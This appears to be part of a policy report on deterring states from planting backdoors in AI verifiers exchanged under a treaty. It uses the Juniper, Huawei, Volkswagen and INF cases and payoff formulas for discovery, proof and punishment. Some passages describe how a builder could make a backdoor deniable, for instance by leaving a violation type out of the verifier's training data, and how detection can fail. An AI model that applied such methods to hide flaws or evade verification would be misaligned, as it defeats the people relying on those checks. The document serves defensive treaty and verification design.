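A proven fault in a verifier may be a mistake by the builder, a change made by an intruder, or a backdoor planted by the builder. A security breach at Juniper Networks, a US company that makes network equipment, shows how hard it can be to tell these apart.

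In 2008, Juniper released a version of ScreenOS, its firewall operating system, that used the random number generator Dual_EC_DRBG with Juniper's own constant. Juniper later said that a second generator processed the output, which would have made Dual_EC_DRBG's known weakness harmless. Because of a coding error, the second generator never ran. The same release also lengthened from 20 to 32 bytes a random value that the firewall sends unencrypted, which gave anyone with the right secret key enough data to predict later values and decrypt traffic.

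In 2012, someone changed the constant in Juniper's source code, so that the holder of a different key could read the traffic. Juniper announced in December 2015 that it had found unauthorized code. No test of the random numbers could have revealed the change, because the output looked just as random as before.

The 2012 change was deliberate, and Juniper appears to have been its victim. The events of 2008 are harder to classify, because the error that disabled the second generator could have been an ordinary mistake. Researchers who later analyzed the software bought a Juniper device, inserted a constant of their own and decrypted its traffic. This proved that the weakness could be exploited, but not that anyone had intended it. The researchers could not tell whether anyone held a key to Juniper's original constant, and Juniper did not explain how it had chosen that constant.

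Years after the Juniper breach was announced, members of the US Congress were still trying to establish its root cause and the NSA's role, according to CyberScoop's *After SolarWinds breach, lawmakers ask NSA for help*. In September 2021, a Bloomberg report carried by The Star, *Juniper breach mystery starts to clear with new details on hackers*, still called the breach an "enduring mystery". Bloomberg traced the attacks to Chinese hackers and described a role for the Pentagon, but a news report nearly six years later is a weak basis for punishing a state.

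A builder accused of planting a backdoor could likewise blame an intruder, and might be telling the truth. A treaty could hold the builder responsible for any unauthorized change, whoever made it. This would encourage builders to protect their code, but it would also punish the victims of intrusions. A third state could then wreck the agreement by planting a backdoor and letting the recipient find it.

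Builders can also design a backdoor to look like a mistake. Muffett's *Matt Green on the NSA Juniper Backdoor revelations & strong-arming* reproduces a thread in which the cryptographer Matthew Green calls the Dual_EC_DRBG backdoor unsubtle but "deniable". Serious people could see that the design was open to abuse and still believe that nobody would abuse it. The builder of a verifier could do something similar by leaving one kind of violation out of the training data. The verifier would then miss such violations, and the gap would look like an oversight. Ordinary testing is more likely to find such a gap than a secret trigger, but the recipient would find it much harder to prove that the gap was deliberate.

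British reviews of equipment from Huawei, a Chinese telecommunications company, closely parallel a recipient's examination of a rival's verifier. According to Fortune (2019), Huawei agreed in 2010 to set up the Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) in Britain, where its employees would help representatives of GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency. ITPro's *Huawei kit contained flaws of 'national significance', NCSC reports* describes the centre as owned by Huawei, directed by Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, and overseen by an independent board.

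The *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre Oversight Board 2018 Annual Report* (2018) gave only "limited assurance" that Britain could sufficiently reduce the long-term risks to national security. According to the law firm Skadden's *UK Government Issues Report on Huawei* (2019), the next year's report found "serious and systematic defects" in Huawei's software engineering and security competence. Fortune notes that an attacker who exploited them could have stopped networks from working. In 2019, the centre dealt with a flaw of "national significance" before anyone could exploit it. In both the 2019 and 2020 reports, British officials said they did not believe Chinese state interference had caused the defects.

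These reports don't show that the equipment was free of backdoors. Poor engineering makes a planted flaw easier to deny, because many innocent flaws look like it. If a product contains one planted flaw and 99 genuine mistakes that look similar, a flaw picked at random has a 1 percent chance of being the planted one. With only one genuine mistake, the chance is 50 percent. A treaty that sets strict quality standards for the verifier would therefore reduce accidental faults and make deliberate ones easier to prove.

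### The cost of revealing how one knows

A recipient may have proof of cheating but not want to publish it. Asharov and Orlandi describe a cryptographic version of this problem. Suppose Alice sends Bob her encrypted data, and he cheats in a later step. She could prove it by publishing their messages and her secret key, but Bob could then use the key to read her data. Asharov and Orlandi therefore require that a certificate reveal nothing about the accuser's private data.

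Intelligence services have no comparable way to protect their sources. President Reagan's use of the Libyan intercepts strengthened his accusation but made Crypto AG's customers suspicious. If a recipient learned of a backdoor from an engineer in the builder's laboratory, publishing what it knows might expose the engineer, and if it used a secret test, publishing would reveal the test. A recipient that values punishing the builder at 10 and protecting its source at 15 will keep quiet.

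The recipient can sometimes use secret information to find evidence that it can publish. If a spy supplies the trigger, the recipient can demonstrate it without revealing the source. But the builder will ask who knew the trigger, and if only five people did, the spy is in danger.

### Proof in the deterrence condition

Write a for the *proof probability*, the chance that a discovered backdoor can be shown to third parties to be deliberate. Assume that a discovery always ends the builder's gain but that the builder pays the penalty only if the recipient proves intent, and that proof always leads to punishment, which the next section questions. Planting then has three possible outcomes. The backdoor stays hidden and the builder gains g, the recipient finds it but cannot prove intent and the builder gets 0, or the recipient proves intent and the builder loses L. The expected payoff is

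(1 − p)g − paL,

and planting is worse than honesty when

p > g/(g + aL).

With a discovery probability of 20 percent and a proof probability of 50 percent, planting the backdoor has an expected payoff of 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 0.5 × 90 = 8 − 9 = −1, so deterrence barely holds. The expected payoff was −10 when every discovery led to punishment.

| Proof probability (a) | Discovery probability needed to deter | Payoff of planting when p = 20% |
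|---|---|---|
| 100% | above 10% | −10 |
| 50% | above 18% | −1 |
| 30% | above 27% | 2.6 |
| 10% | above 53% | 6.2 |

At a discovery probability of 20 percent, *a* has to exceed 44 percent to deter planting. If the recipient could prove intent after half of all discoveries but kept quiet in 40 percent of those cases to protect a source, *a* would effectively fall to 30 percent and planting would pay. Planting would also pay with *a* at 50 percent if the builder kept its gain after discovery, since its expected payoff would be 10 − 9 = 1.

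An unproved discovery may still hurt the builder, because the recipient will trust it less and may cooperate less in other areas. If the builder loses 10 this way, its expected payoff in the case with a = 50 percent falls from −1 to −2. This helps deter cheating, but a private loss of this size cannot replace a public penalty of 90.

The builder can influence both p and a through its choice of backdoor. Suppose a secret trigger has a 10 percent chance of discovery and a 90 percent chance of proof after discovery, while a deliberate gap in the training data has a 40 percent chance of discovery but only a 10 percent chance of proof. If both are equally useful while hidden, the expected payoff is 9 − 8.1 = 0.9 for the trigger and 6 − 3.6 = 2.4 for the gap. The builder therefore prefers the gap, even though it is four times as likely to be discovered.

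### Punishing the innocent

Third parties can raise a by accepting weaker evidence, but they will then convict more honest builders. Suppose a verifier from an honest builder has a 10 percent chance of containing an innocent flaw that the recipient reports as a backdoor. Suppose also that a conviction lowers a builder's payoff by 90, whether the builder is honest or guilty, and that a failed accusation doesn't change an honest builder's payoff. The next table uses invented conviction rates to compare four standards of proof, again with a 20 percent chance of discovering a real backdoor.

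| Standard of proof | Guilty builders convicted after discovery | Honest builders convicted after accusation | Payoff of planting | Payoff of honesty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every accusation succeeds | 100% | 100% | −10 | −9 |
| Low | 80% | 30% | −6.4 | −2.7 |
| Medium | 50% | 5% | −1 | −0.45 |
| High | 20% | 0% | 4.4 | 0 |

The low standard gives the builder the most reason to be honest, since honesty leaves it 3.7 better off than planting. Convicting everyone reduces that difference to 1, because honest builders then suffer almost as much as guilty ones. The high standard protects every honest builder but makes planting profitable. An honest builder may also decline to supply a verifier. If it loses 2 by staying out of the agreement, it will prefer that to the expected loss of 2.7 under the low standard.

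*Collective deterrence as a classification problem* (2026) describes the same trade-off for a coalition that votes on whether to retaliate against an attack. The coalition makes a false positive when it mistakes an accident for an attack or blames an attack on the wrong adversary. Voting can improve the trade-off if the members judge independently. Suppose each of five states recognizes a planted backdoor 70 percent of the time and mistakes an innocent flaw for one 10 percent of the time. If one vote is enough to convict, they convict nearly every guilty builder but also 41 percent of honest ones. If they require three votes, they convict 84 percent of guilty builders and fewer than 1 percent of honest ones. But if all five rely on the same file from the recipient, they will make the same errors, and voting will barely improve their accuracy.

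### The overcautious detector

*Fraud Detection and Deterrence in Electronic Voting Machines* (Vora and Kulkarni, 2023) shows how much an adversary can gain if a detector tolerates too few false alarms. In the paper's model, an adversary can replace all the votes stored in a voting machine but cannot change the number of votes. The detector sees only the stored votes. If it declares fraud, the election is void. Frequent alarms would damage public faith in elections, so the detector keeps the probability of a false alarm at or below a limit γ and, within that limit, tries to miss as little fraud as possible.

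Let P be the probability that the adversary's candidate wins without interference. The adversary leaves a genuine win alone and replaces a loss with a winning set of votes, choosing among winning sets in the proportions in which they would occur naturally. The stored votes then always show a win, and forged wins look exactly like genuine ones. All the detector can do is void a random share s of wins. Genuine wins occur with probability P, so the probability of a false alarm is Ps, and the limit γ allows s to be at most γ/P. The adversary therefore wins with probability

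1 − γ/P,

or never, if γ is at least as large as P. A candidate with an even chance in a fair election wins 90 percent of the time if the detector tolerates only 5 percent false alarms. So does a candidate with a 10 percent chance if the detector tolerates 1 percent.

Vora and Kulkarni define the *deterrence threshold* as the lowest γ at which the adversary wins no more often than its candidate would in a fair election. Setting the adversary's chance of winning, 1 − γ/P, equal to the candidate's chance in a fair election, P, gives γ = P(1 − P). The threshold is highest, at 25 percent, when P is 50 percent.

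This is a weaker kind of deterrence than in the running example. With P at 50 percent and γ at 25 percent, the detector voids half of all wins. An adversary that manipulates the votes wins 50 percent of the time. Without manipulation it wins only 25 percent of the time, because the detector also voids half of its genuine wins, so the adversary still does better by manipulating. The model has no penalty for fraud beyond losing the election, so the detector can limit what the adversary gains without removing the incentive to manipulate.

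The results for large elections are more extreme. If a candidate is clearly less popular than a rival, its chance P of winning an honest election by luck shrinks exponentially as the number of voters grows. If the detector lowers γ even faster, the adversary's chance of winning approaches certainty. If γ falls more slowly, it eventually exceeds P, so the detector can void every win by that candidate and the adversary never succeeds.

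The recipient of a verifier should therefore compare how often it is willing to falsely accuse honest builders with how often they would produce the same evidence. If a fifth of honest verifiers have flaws that look like triggers, a recipient willing to falsely accuse 1 percent of honest builders can act on only one in 20 of those flaws. If honest training almost never produces a mismatch with the signed records, the recipient can act on every mismatch.

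Unlike the detector in the voting model, a recipient can withdraw a verifier without accusing anyone. Suppose it acts on weaker evidence and withdraws 40 percent of backdoored verifiers instead of 20 percent, but still proves intent in only 10 percent of all cases. The expected payoff from planting a backdoor then falls from −1 to 0.6 × 10 − 0.1 × 90 = −3. The recipient will also have to withdraw and replace more honest verifiers, but it need not punish their builders.

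## Penalties and whether they are imposed

Proving that a builder planted a backdoor costs the builder little unless somebody then punishes it. Punishment is a separate decision, and governments may put it off or drop it because it would hurt them too. Write r for the *punishment probability*, the chance that the builder has to pay the penalty once the recipient has proved the backdoor deliberate. The expected payoff of planting becomes

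(1 − p)g − parL,

and planting is worse than honesty when

p > g/(g + arL).

The earlier calculations in effect set r at 100 percent, meaning that every proven case leads to punishment. Suppose instead that only half do. With p at 20 percent and a at 50 percent, a builder that plants a backdoor incurs the penalty with probability 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 5 percent. Planting then has an expected payoff of 8 − 4.5 = 3.5, so deterrence fails.

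| Punishment probability (r) | Discovery probability needed to deter | Payoff of planting when p = 20% and a = 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | above 18% | −1 |
| 75% | above 23% | 1.25 |
| 50% | above 31% | 3.5 |
| 25% | above 47% | 5.75 |
| 10% | above 69% | 7.1 |

To restore deterrence in this example, the recipient would have to raise r above 89 percent or raise the penalty from 90 to more than 160. Raising the penalty looks easier, since it only requires changing a number in the treaty.

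### Becker's trade-off

The economist Gary Becker gave the classic argument for relying on heavy penalties in *Crime and Punishment: An Economic Approach* (1968). He assumes that people commit an offense if they expect more from it than from other uses of their time. Suppose an offense brings Y, the probability of conviction is p, and the punishment is equivalent to losing f. A risk-neutral offender then expects Y − pf, so only the product of p and f matters. A 50 percent chance of losing 20 deters as well as a 1 percent chance of losing 1,000.

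A high probability of conviction costs more than a severe punishment because it requires more police, judges and juries. If offenders are risk-neutral, a government can halve the probability, double the punishment and save money without changing the amount of crime. Becker concluded that the cheapest policy for such offenders is to push p close to zero and make f very large. The conclusion is even stronger for offenders who dislike risk. His p covers every step up to conviction and punishment, so for a verifier it corresponds to the product par.

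The argument assumes that offenders give equal weight to probability and punishment. Becker himself doubted this. Data on serious crimes in US states suggested that offenders responded more to the probability of conviction than to the punishment, which in his model means that they prefer risk. A government that would fall from power even after a modest loss can behave the same way.

Becker's argument also requires that a heavier penalty leave the chance of conviction unchanged. He noted that judges and juries may refuse to convict if they find the punishment too harsh, and English history gives good evidence that they do. *How Punishment Severity Affects Jury Verdicts* (Bindler and Hjalmarsson, 2018) studies cases at the Old Bailey, London's main criminal court, from 1772 to 1871. Parliament abolished the death penalty for different offenses at different times, so the study could compare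 offenses that had just lost it with others that had not. It also examines the American Revolution, which temporarily stopped Britain from shipping convicts overseas. When punishments became milder, juries convicted more often, and the effect was large and permanent.

Unlike jurors, who were supposed to consider only whether the defendant was guilty, a government deciding whether to punish a rival can consider anything, so its willingness to punish may fall even faster as the penalty rises. Suppose that raising L from 90 to 190 lowers r from 50 to 20 percent. The expected penalty then falls from 4.5 to 3.8, which makes planting more attractive. A penalty of 60 with r at 95 percent would deter planting better than either, because the expected penalty would be 5.7.

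Finally, punishment must do little harm to those who impose it. Becker treats a fine as almost no loss to society, because others receive what the offender pays. Society loses more from prison than the prisoner does, because it must also pay for guards and buildings. Trade sanctions are more like prison. If a sanction lowers the builder's payoff by 90 and that of the recipient's side by 30, the recipient has a strong reason to waive the sanction after it stops using the verifier, because punishing the builder will not undo the harm, and the builder can foresee this. Tsebelis identified another drawback of heavy penalties, which is that a recipient not bound to its inspection plan may respond to them by examining less.

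### Certainty and severity in the field

*Criminal Deterrence* (Chalfin and McCrary, 2017) reviews economic research and finds considerable evidence that crime responds to policing, but far less that it responds to the severity of sanctions. The Death Penalty Information Center's *Deterrence Is Based on Certainty of Apprehension, Not Severity of Punishment* summarizes a similar conclusion by the criminologist Daniel Nagin, who attributes deterrence mainly to the certainty of being caught and less to the legal consequences that follow.

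Some of the clearest evidence on policing comes from Buenos Aires. After terrorists bombed a Jewish community center there in July 1994, the government posted police outside every Jewish and Muslim institution in the city. Their locations had nothing to do with car theft. Di Tella and Schargrodsky (2004), in *Do Police Reduce Crime?*, found that car thefts fell by about 75 percent on the guarded blocks compared with unguarded ones. They found no measurable effect one or two blocks away.

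Lee and McCrary (2017), in *The Deterrence Effect of Prison*, used arrest records from Florida to test whether harsher punishment deters crime. Punishments there become much harsher on an offender's eighteenth birthday, so offending should have dropped sharply at that age if severity were a strong deterrent. The odds of offending fell by only about 2 percent, and the data rule out a fall of 11 percent or more. A very large increase in punishment had more effect in California, where a third serious conviction could bring 25 years to life. Helland and Tabarrok (2007), in *Does Three Strikes Deter?*, compared people with two such convictions to people who had been tried for two but convicted of only one. The threat of a third-strike sentence reduced arrests by 17 to 20 percent.

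These results are a weak guide to how strongly a state would respond. Many offenders in the studies were young, acted on impulse and gave little weight to prison years far in the future. A government planning a backdoor has lawyers and analysts, so it probably knows the likely penalty better than young offenders in Florida know the sentencing law. The police in Buenos Aires may also have prevented thefts simply by standing next to the cars. And the studies compare heavy punishments with heavier ones, while a state that breaks a treaty may face no punishment.

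Deterrence also requires severe penalties. *Inspection Games with Local and Global Allocation Bounds* (Deutsch, Golany and colleagues, 2013) describes a model by Haphuriwat and others in which an inspector can both inspect and retaliate. Unless retaliation would harm the violator severely, the inspector probably has to inspect everything. Partial inspection can deter violations in theory but may not in practice.

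Under the formula for a verifier, raising the probability of discovery deters slightly more than raising the penalty by the same proportion, even if the builder is risk neutral. Raising the penalty by a tenth, from 90 to 99, lowers the payoff of planting from 3.5 to 3.05. Raising the discovery probability by a tenth, from 20 to 22 percent, lowers it further, to 2.85, because discovery also ends the builder's gain. Raising r by a tenth has the same effect as raising the penalty by a tenth. The reason to work on r is therefore practical, since increasing a treaty's penalty from 90 to 190 adds no deterrence if nobody expects the parties to impose it.

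### What firms lose when they are caught

Some penalties need no decision by a government. When a company is caught cheating, customers may leave and lenders may charge more. Karpoff, Lee and Martin (2008), in *The Cost to Firms of Cooking the Books*, measured such losses in all 585 cases that US federal authorities brought against companies for misreporting their finances between 1978 and 2002. On average, a firm lost 38 percent of its market value as the news came out.

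Part of that fall only removed the inflation that the false accounts had added to the share price, so it was not punishment. Karpoff and colleagues estimated this part from the assets that firms wrote off, subtracted it along with fines and shareholder settlements, and attributed the rest to lost reputation. For the 384 firms with enough data, the losses divide as follows.

| Source of the loss | Amount | Share of the total |
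|---|---|---|
| Fines by regulators | $5.0 billion | 3.3% |
| Settlements with shareholders | $8.6 billion | 5.6% |
| Correction of the inflated price | $37.4 billion | 24.5% |
| Lost reputation | $101.5 billion | 66.6% |

The reputational loss was about 7.5 times the legal penalties. Regulators fined only 47 of the 585 firms, and half of those fines were below $1 million. But the reputational loss is whatever remains after subtracting the other estimated losses, so it also includes any errors in those estimates, along with the cost of new financial controls and managers' time.

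Karpoff and colleagues found that for each dollar by which a firm had inflated its value, it lost that dollar and another $3.08. If the owners gained the full dollar during the deception, the deterrence condition requires a detection probability above 1/4.08, or about 25 percent. It is unclear whether firms face that much risk. Karpoff and colleagues compared enforcement cases with the number of firms that corrected their accounts and got a very rough detection rate of 40 percent or more. *Financial Crime and Punishment* (de Batz and Kočenda, 2023) cites an estimate that the US authorities catch and sanction only 3.5 percent of misreporting. The penalty would be large enough to deter misreporting at a 40 percent detection rate but far too small at 3.5 percent. This calculation also uses the shareholders' gains and losses, which differ from those of the managers who decide to cheat.

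Later work suggests that published estimates of market losses are too high. De Batz and Kočenda combined 480 estimates from 111 studies of financial crime and found that share prices fell by an average of 4.8 percent in the days around the news. Studies that find large losses are more likely to be published, and correcting for this reduced the average to 2.1 percent. Measured per day, the published losses were more than three times too large. These figures cover only a few days around one announcement, while Karpoff and colleagues added up the losses from a series of announcements, so the correction cannot be applied directly to their 38 percent.

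British data avoid the problem of repeated announcements because, until about 2011, regulators said nothing about an investigation until it was over, then published the finding and the fine together. In *Regulatory Sanctions and Reputational Damage in Financial Markets*, Armour, Mayer and Polo (2017) found that firms' reputational losses were nearly nine times their fines. However, this held only for firms that had harmed their own customers or investors. If the victims were third parties who did not trade with the firm, its share price did not react. In a VoxEU column, the researchers concluded that regulators should impose much heavier penalties in such cases, because the firm suffers no market penalty.

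Mirova's *The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations* describes a study by Karpoff, Lott and Wehrly of 478 environmental violations between 1980 and 2000. The firms lost market value, but the losses were about as large as the legal penalties, so damage to reputation accounted for little of the loss.

### Volkswagen

The Volkswagen emissions case is unusually similar to that of a verifier with a backdoor, because software in the company's diesel cars detected laboratory emissions tests from cues such as speed and steering wheel position. During a test, the software turned the pollution controls fully on. On the road, it turned them down, and the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Volkswagen installed the software in about 11 million cars worldwide.

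Researchers at West Virginia University found the discrepancy by testing the cars on ordinary roads with measuring equipment on board. They published their results in May 2014. Volkswagen blamed technical problems and offered a software update, which did not solve the problem. It admitted the deception to US regulators in September 2015, after they made clear they would not approve its 2016 diesel models without an explanation. The regulators could withhold approval without proving intent.

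Volkswagen lost about a third of its market value, roughly €25 billion, in the two trading days after the news became public. It agreed to pay $4.3 billion in US criminal and civil penalties in 2017 and a €1 billion German fine in 2018. Settlements with US car owners and regulators came to as much as $14.7 billion. By 2020, the company put the total cost of the affair, including fines, buybacks, repairs and compensation, at more than €30 billion.

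Adding the market loss to the legal costs would count some of the damage twice, because shareholders sold partly in expectation of those costs. The costs eventually exceeded the initial fall in market value, so there is no clear sign of a separate reputational penalty. Governments and courts imposed most of the punishment, and Volkswagen still sold more vehicles than any other carmaker in 2016.

The prospect of punishment did not deter Volkswagen. In 1998, seven truck engine makers settled similar US charges for about $1 billion, of which only $83 million was a civil penalty. Volkswagen may have expected to pay about as little, or not to be caught at all.

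### The reputation of a state

A builder that plants a backdoor harms a recipient that relies on its product as a customer would, but it may not suffer the large reputational loss that the analogy with the British firms suggests. A firm's customers can go elsewhere, whereas if only two states can build the most advanced AI, each has to negotiate with the other whatever it thinks of the other's honesty. The recipient can still demand stricter terms next time, which makes every later agreement more burdensome for both sides.

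Third countries have more choice, since they can buy AI systems from somebody else, but the lost sales would fall mostly on the builder's technology companies. If exporters lose 18 from a scandal and the intelligence agency that planted the backdoor loses 2, an agency acting on its own may consider only its own loss of 2.

Exposure can have few public consequences. No country publicly sanctioned the United States or Germany after the Crypto AG operation was exposed. Some customers may have retaliated privately, and others may have stayed silent because they ran similar operations or depended on the United States for their security. A recipient should therefore treat reputational damage as a small and uncertain addition to L, and rely mainly on penalties that somebody has promised to impose.

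### What follows detection

In January 1961, Fred Iklé, an analyst at the RAND Corporation who later headed the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, published *After Detection—What?* in *Foreign Affairs*. The debate on disarmament was then mostly about how to detect violations. Iklé argued that the prospect of detection would deter a state from violating an agreement only if the state feared what would happen next. A state entering an agreement therefore has to ask whether it will be politically and militarily able to respond to a violation.

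He doubted it for several reasons. The violator can deny the facts or claim that the agreement permits its conduct, which gives reluctant governments an excuse to wait. People around the world may condemn the violation at first and then lose interest. The injured state can rearm, but this costs money and requires its government to tell voters that the agreement has failed. Democracies may find this especially hard. Germany's rearmament in the 1930s was no secret in Britain, yet Prime Minister Stanley Baldwin told Parliament in 1936 that a few years earlier he could not have won an election on a promise to rearm.

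In this report's terms, Iklé's question was about r. The dispute over the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty provided a test case more than half a century later.

### The INF dispute

The United States and the Soviet Union signed the treaty in 1987. It banned ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometers, and the two sides destroyed nearly 2,700 of them. Inspections ended in 2001, as the treaty provided, and after that each side depended on its own intelligence.

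According to US intelligence, Russia began flight tests of a new cruise missile, the 9M729, in 2008. It tested the missile over long distances from a fixed launcher, which the INF Treaty allowed for some purposes, and over short distances from a mobile one. Together, the tests let Russia develop a mobile missile with a range the treaty banned, and the United States took years to respond.

| Date | Event |
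|---|---|
| 2013 | US officials raise the matter with Russia in private |
| July 2014 | The United States formally finds Russia in violation |
| March 2017 | A US general confirms that Russia has deployed the missile |
| December 2017 | The United States restricts exports to two Russian firms and begins research on a missile of its own |
| December 2018 | The United States, with NATO's support, gives Russia 60 days to comply |
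| February 2019 | The United States gives six months' notice of withdrawal |
| August 2019 | The treaty ends |

The treaty ended five years after the formal finding and eleven years after the first test. For most of that time, Russia denied that any such missile existed. After the United States publicly named it in late 2017, Russia acknowledged the missile but said its range was less than 500 kilometers. In January 2019, Russia displayed a launcher and a missile container. The United States replied that nobody could judge a missile's range by looking at its container. Russia also made its own accusations, including that US missile-defense launchers in Romania could fire forbidden cruise missiles.

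All of NATO had endorsed the US finding by December 2018, but the main obstacle was that the allies had few penalties left that they were willing to impose. They had already sanctioned Russia over its 2014 seizure of Crimea, so further sanctions could do less additional damage. Export restrictions on two arms manufacturers were a small penalty compared with the value to Russia of a new class of missile.

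### Does ending the treaty punish the violator?

The heaviest penalty the United States imposed was withdrawing from the INF Treaty, which may not have penalized Russia at all. In October 2007, President Vladimir Putin said that Russia would find it difficult to stay in the treaty while neighboring countries developed the kinds of missiles it banned. Russia could have withdrawn legally on six months' notice, but that would have freed the United States to build such missiles too. By cheating, Russia gained several years in which only the United States followed the rules. When the treaty ended, Russia was roughly where it would have been if it had withdrawn openly, except that it had a missile ready.

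The United States left the treaty partly in response to Russia and partly because some officials wanted to leave anyway. The US government also cited China, which had never joined the treaty and had built many missiles that the treaty would have banned.

Russia did face some consequences. The United States tested a ground-launched cruise missile with a previously banned range 16 days after the treaty ended. In July 2024, the United States and Germany announced that US forces would station long-range missiles in Germany from 2026. If Russia's leaders regard such missiles in Europe as a serious threat, ending the treaty did punish them, but only after a long delay.

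Suppose that 60 of the builder's penalty of 90 consists of losing the benefits of the agreement. If the builder later wants the agreement to end, and would gain 5 if it did, the penalty shrinks to 30 − 5 = 25. With p at 20 percent and both a and r at 50 percent, the payoff of planting rises from 3.5 to 6.75. The recipient may not notice the change, because the builder has good reason to keep praising the agreement. Ending the agreement would also remove whatever protection it still gives the recipient, which lowers r.

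Withholding something the violator wants can work better than ending a treaty it dislikes. In 1983, the United States discovered that the Soviet Union was building a radar near Krasnoyarsk that breached the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. The United States stayed in the treaty but said it would not conclude a new one on strategic weapons until the radar was gone. In 1989, the Soviet government admitted the violation and agreed to dismantle the radar. It had also become much keener on good relations with the West, so the threat alone may not explain its decision. Still, the Soviet leadership wanted the new treaty, whereas the one the United States ended in 2019 was one Russia had complained about for years.

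### Consequences agreed in advance

A treaty could specify what happens after a proven violation, so that governments do not have to decide under pressure. The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran did this through a mechanism called *snapback*. A participant could report a serious breach to the UN Security Council, and the old UN sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Council voted to keep them lifted. A permanent member can normally use its veto to block sanctions, but because this vote was on keeping them lifted, a veto would let them return.

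An automatic rule can remove the vote on punishment, but somebody still has to start the process and others still have to enforce the result. Britain, France and Germany triggered snapback in August 2025, and, as designed, Russia and China could not prevent the sanctions on Iran from returning a month later. However, Iran had begun exceeding the agreement's limits in 2019, after the United States left it, so the Europeans had waited six years. Russia and China also declared the procedure invalid and refused to recognize the sanctions.

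Governments can also suspend their own rules. The European Union's treaties allow fines for member states that run excessive budget deficits. In 2003, finance ministers suspended the procedures against France and Germany, and in 2016 the fines for Spain and Portugal were set at zero.

Automatic punishment may also make third parties more reluctant to find a violation. Suppose a treaty raises r from 50 to 90 percent, but the states that judge the evidence become more cautious and a falls from 50 to 30 percent. The product of a and r rises only from 25 to 27 percent, and planting still has a payoff of about 3.1. The treaty should therefore separate judging the facts from imposing the penalty, for instance by leaving the facts to a technical panel that has no say in the penalty.

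### Reciprocal exposure

Each state could also grant the other access that it can withdraw as a penalty. For example, both might admit the other's verifiers to their laboratories or share data that the other values. If the recipient finds a backdoor, it can cut off the builder's access at once. It doesn't need support from allies or proof that would convince them, much as the US regulators could withhold approval from Volkswagen.

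Such a penalty follows almost every discovery, so it can be much smaller. If the builder loses x whenever the recipient finds a backdoor, in addition to the existing penalties, planting has a payoff of 3.5 − 0.2x, so any x above 17.5 deters planting. To get the same effect from the penalty that requires proof and a joint decision, the recipient's side would have to raise it by more than 70.

The weakness is that honest builders will lose access too. If 10 percent of honest verifiers contain a flaw that the recipient mistakes for a backdoor, honesty has a payoff of −0.1x, and x has to exceed 35 for planting a backdoor to be the worse choice. The recipient might also invent a backdoor as an excuse to withdraw its own concessions. The arrangement also requires both sides to have something comparable to lose. A state far behind in AI may have no verifier its rival would want and little data worth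 sharing. If it has nothing the builder values, x is close to zero.

### Deposits

The builder could instead deposit money or other assets with a third party before anyone accuses it. The third party would return the deposit when the verifier goes out of use, or keep it as the penalty if a panel found a deliberate backdoor. Faust and colleagues require such deposits in their cryptographic protocol, where a program can judge the evidence, but people would have to judge the evidence about a verifier.

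Hostile states have used a similar arrangement. Under the agreement that ended the Iran hostage crisis in 1981, $1 billion of Iranian money went into an account at a subsidiary of the Dutch central bank, to pay American claimants who won their cases before a tribunal in The Hague. Iran also promised to refill the account whenever it fell below $500 million. The account paid the successful claimants even though the two governments remained enemies, but the promise to refill it was less reliable. The tribunal ruled in 2000 that Iran had failed to keep the account at the required level since late 1992.

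If the builder in the running example forfeits a deposit D after every proven violation, and the other penalties stay the same, the payoff of planting is 3.5 − 0.1D. A deposit of more than 35 therefore deters planting.

A builder has good reasons to refuse. It has to trust the holder to resist pressure from the recipient, and it may be wary of keeping money abroad after Western governments froze roughly $300 billion of Russia's central bank reserves in 2022 over the invasion of Ukraine. The builder may also fear that the panel will be biased or mistaken. If the forfeited money went to the recipient, the recipient would have a reason to look harder for backdoors, but also a reason to fabricate them. Paying the money to a neutral fund would remove both incentives.

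The size of the deposit is also hard to set. A military advantage has no market price, and a rich state may be willing to lose even a very large sum for a lead in AI. The required deposit also rises faster than the builder's gain. If the gain doubles from 10 to 20, the required deposit more than triples, to over 115.

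## Discovery in time and discovery too late

Deposits and sanctions deter a builder only if it expects that it can still be penalized when the recipient finds the backdoor. The running example has so far ignored whether the recipient finds the backdoor before or after the builder uses it. The *response window* is the time within which a discovery can still prevent or undo the cheater's gain. If the discovery comes later, the cheater may be punished but keeps the gain.

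In some inspection games, the violator gains more the longer the violation goes undetected. In others, detection after a deadline is worth nothing to the inspector. Avenhaus and Krieger trace both approaches to the stated aims of nuclear safeguards, which are "timely" detection of a diversion and deterrence by the risk of "early" detection.

### A gain that grows until discovery

Suppose a state gains d for each period its violation goes undetected and loses b when inspectors detect it. If detection takes t periods, the state's payoff is dt − b.

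Avenhaus and Krieger work through a small example that fits a year divided into quarters. The state can start a violation at the beginning of any quarter. The inspector makes one surprise visit, at the end of the first, second or third quarter, and a stocktaking at the end of the year reveals any violation still undetected. A violation that starts on the day of the visit or right after it therefore lasts until the stocktaking. The table shows how many quarters each violation lasts if the visit always detects a violation already under way.

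| Violation starts | Visit after 1st quarter | Visit after 2nd quarter | Visit after 3rd quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start of the year | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| After the 1st quarter | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| After the 2nd quarter | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| After the 3rd quarter | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The inspector does best by choosing the three dates with probabilities 1/3, 1/2 and 1/6. A violation that starts immediately then lasts 1/3 × 1 + 1/2 × 2 + 1/6 × 3 = 11/6 quarters on average. Starting after the first or second quarter gives the same average, and starting later gives a shorter one. The state therefore complies if b is more than 11/6 (about 1.83) times d.

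The requirement rises to 2.67 if the visit misses half of all violations and to 3.4 if it misses 80 percent. As the visit becomes useless, the requirement approaches 4, because a violation begun at the start of the year would last all year. A state that can wait to see when the inspector comes also has a slight advantage, which raises the requirement from 11/6 to 2 when the visit misses no violations.

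The inspector does not need to know b and d to choose its plan. The same three probabilities are best when the state is going to cheat, and they also deter it whenever deterrence is possible in this game. If b is more than twice d, the inspector can even announce that it will always inspect in the middle of the year, since no violation could then last longer than two quarters.

The state in this model either complies or violates with certainty, whereas the builder in the simultaneous game planted a backdoor some of the time. *Playing for time* (2005) reports equilibria of the same kind for a sequential model with false alarms. Avenhaus and Krieger say that this pattern still lacks an intuitive explanation. One likely reason for the pattern is that the number of visits is fixed in advance, so the inspector saves nothing by skipping a visit when it expects compliance.

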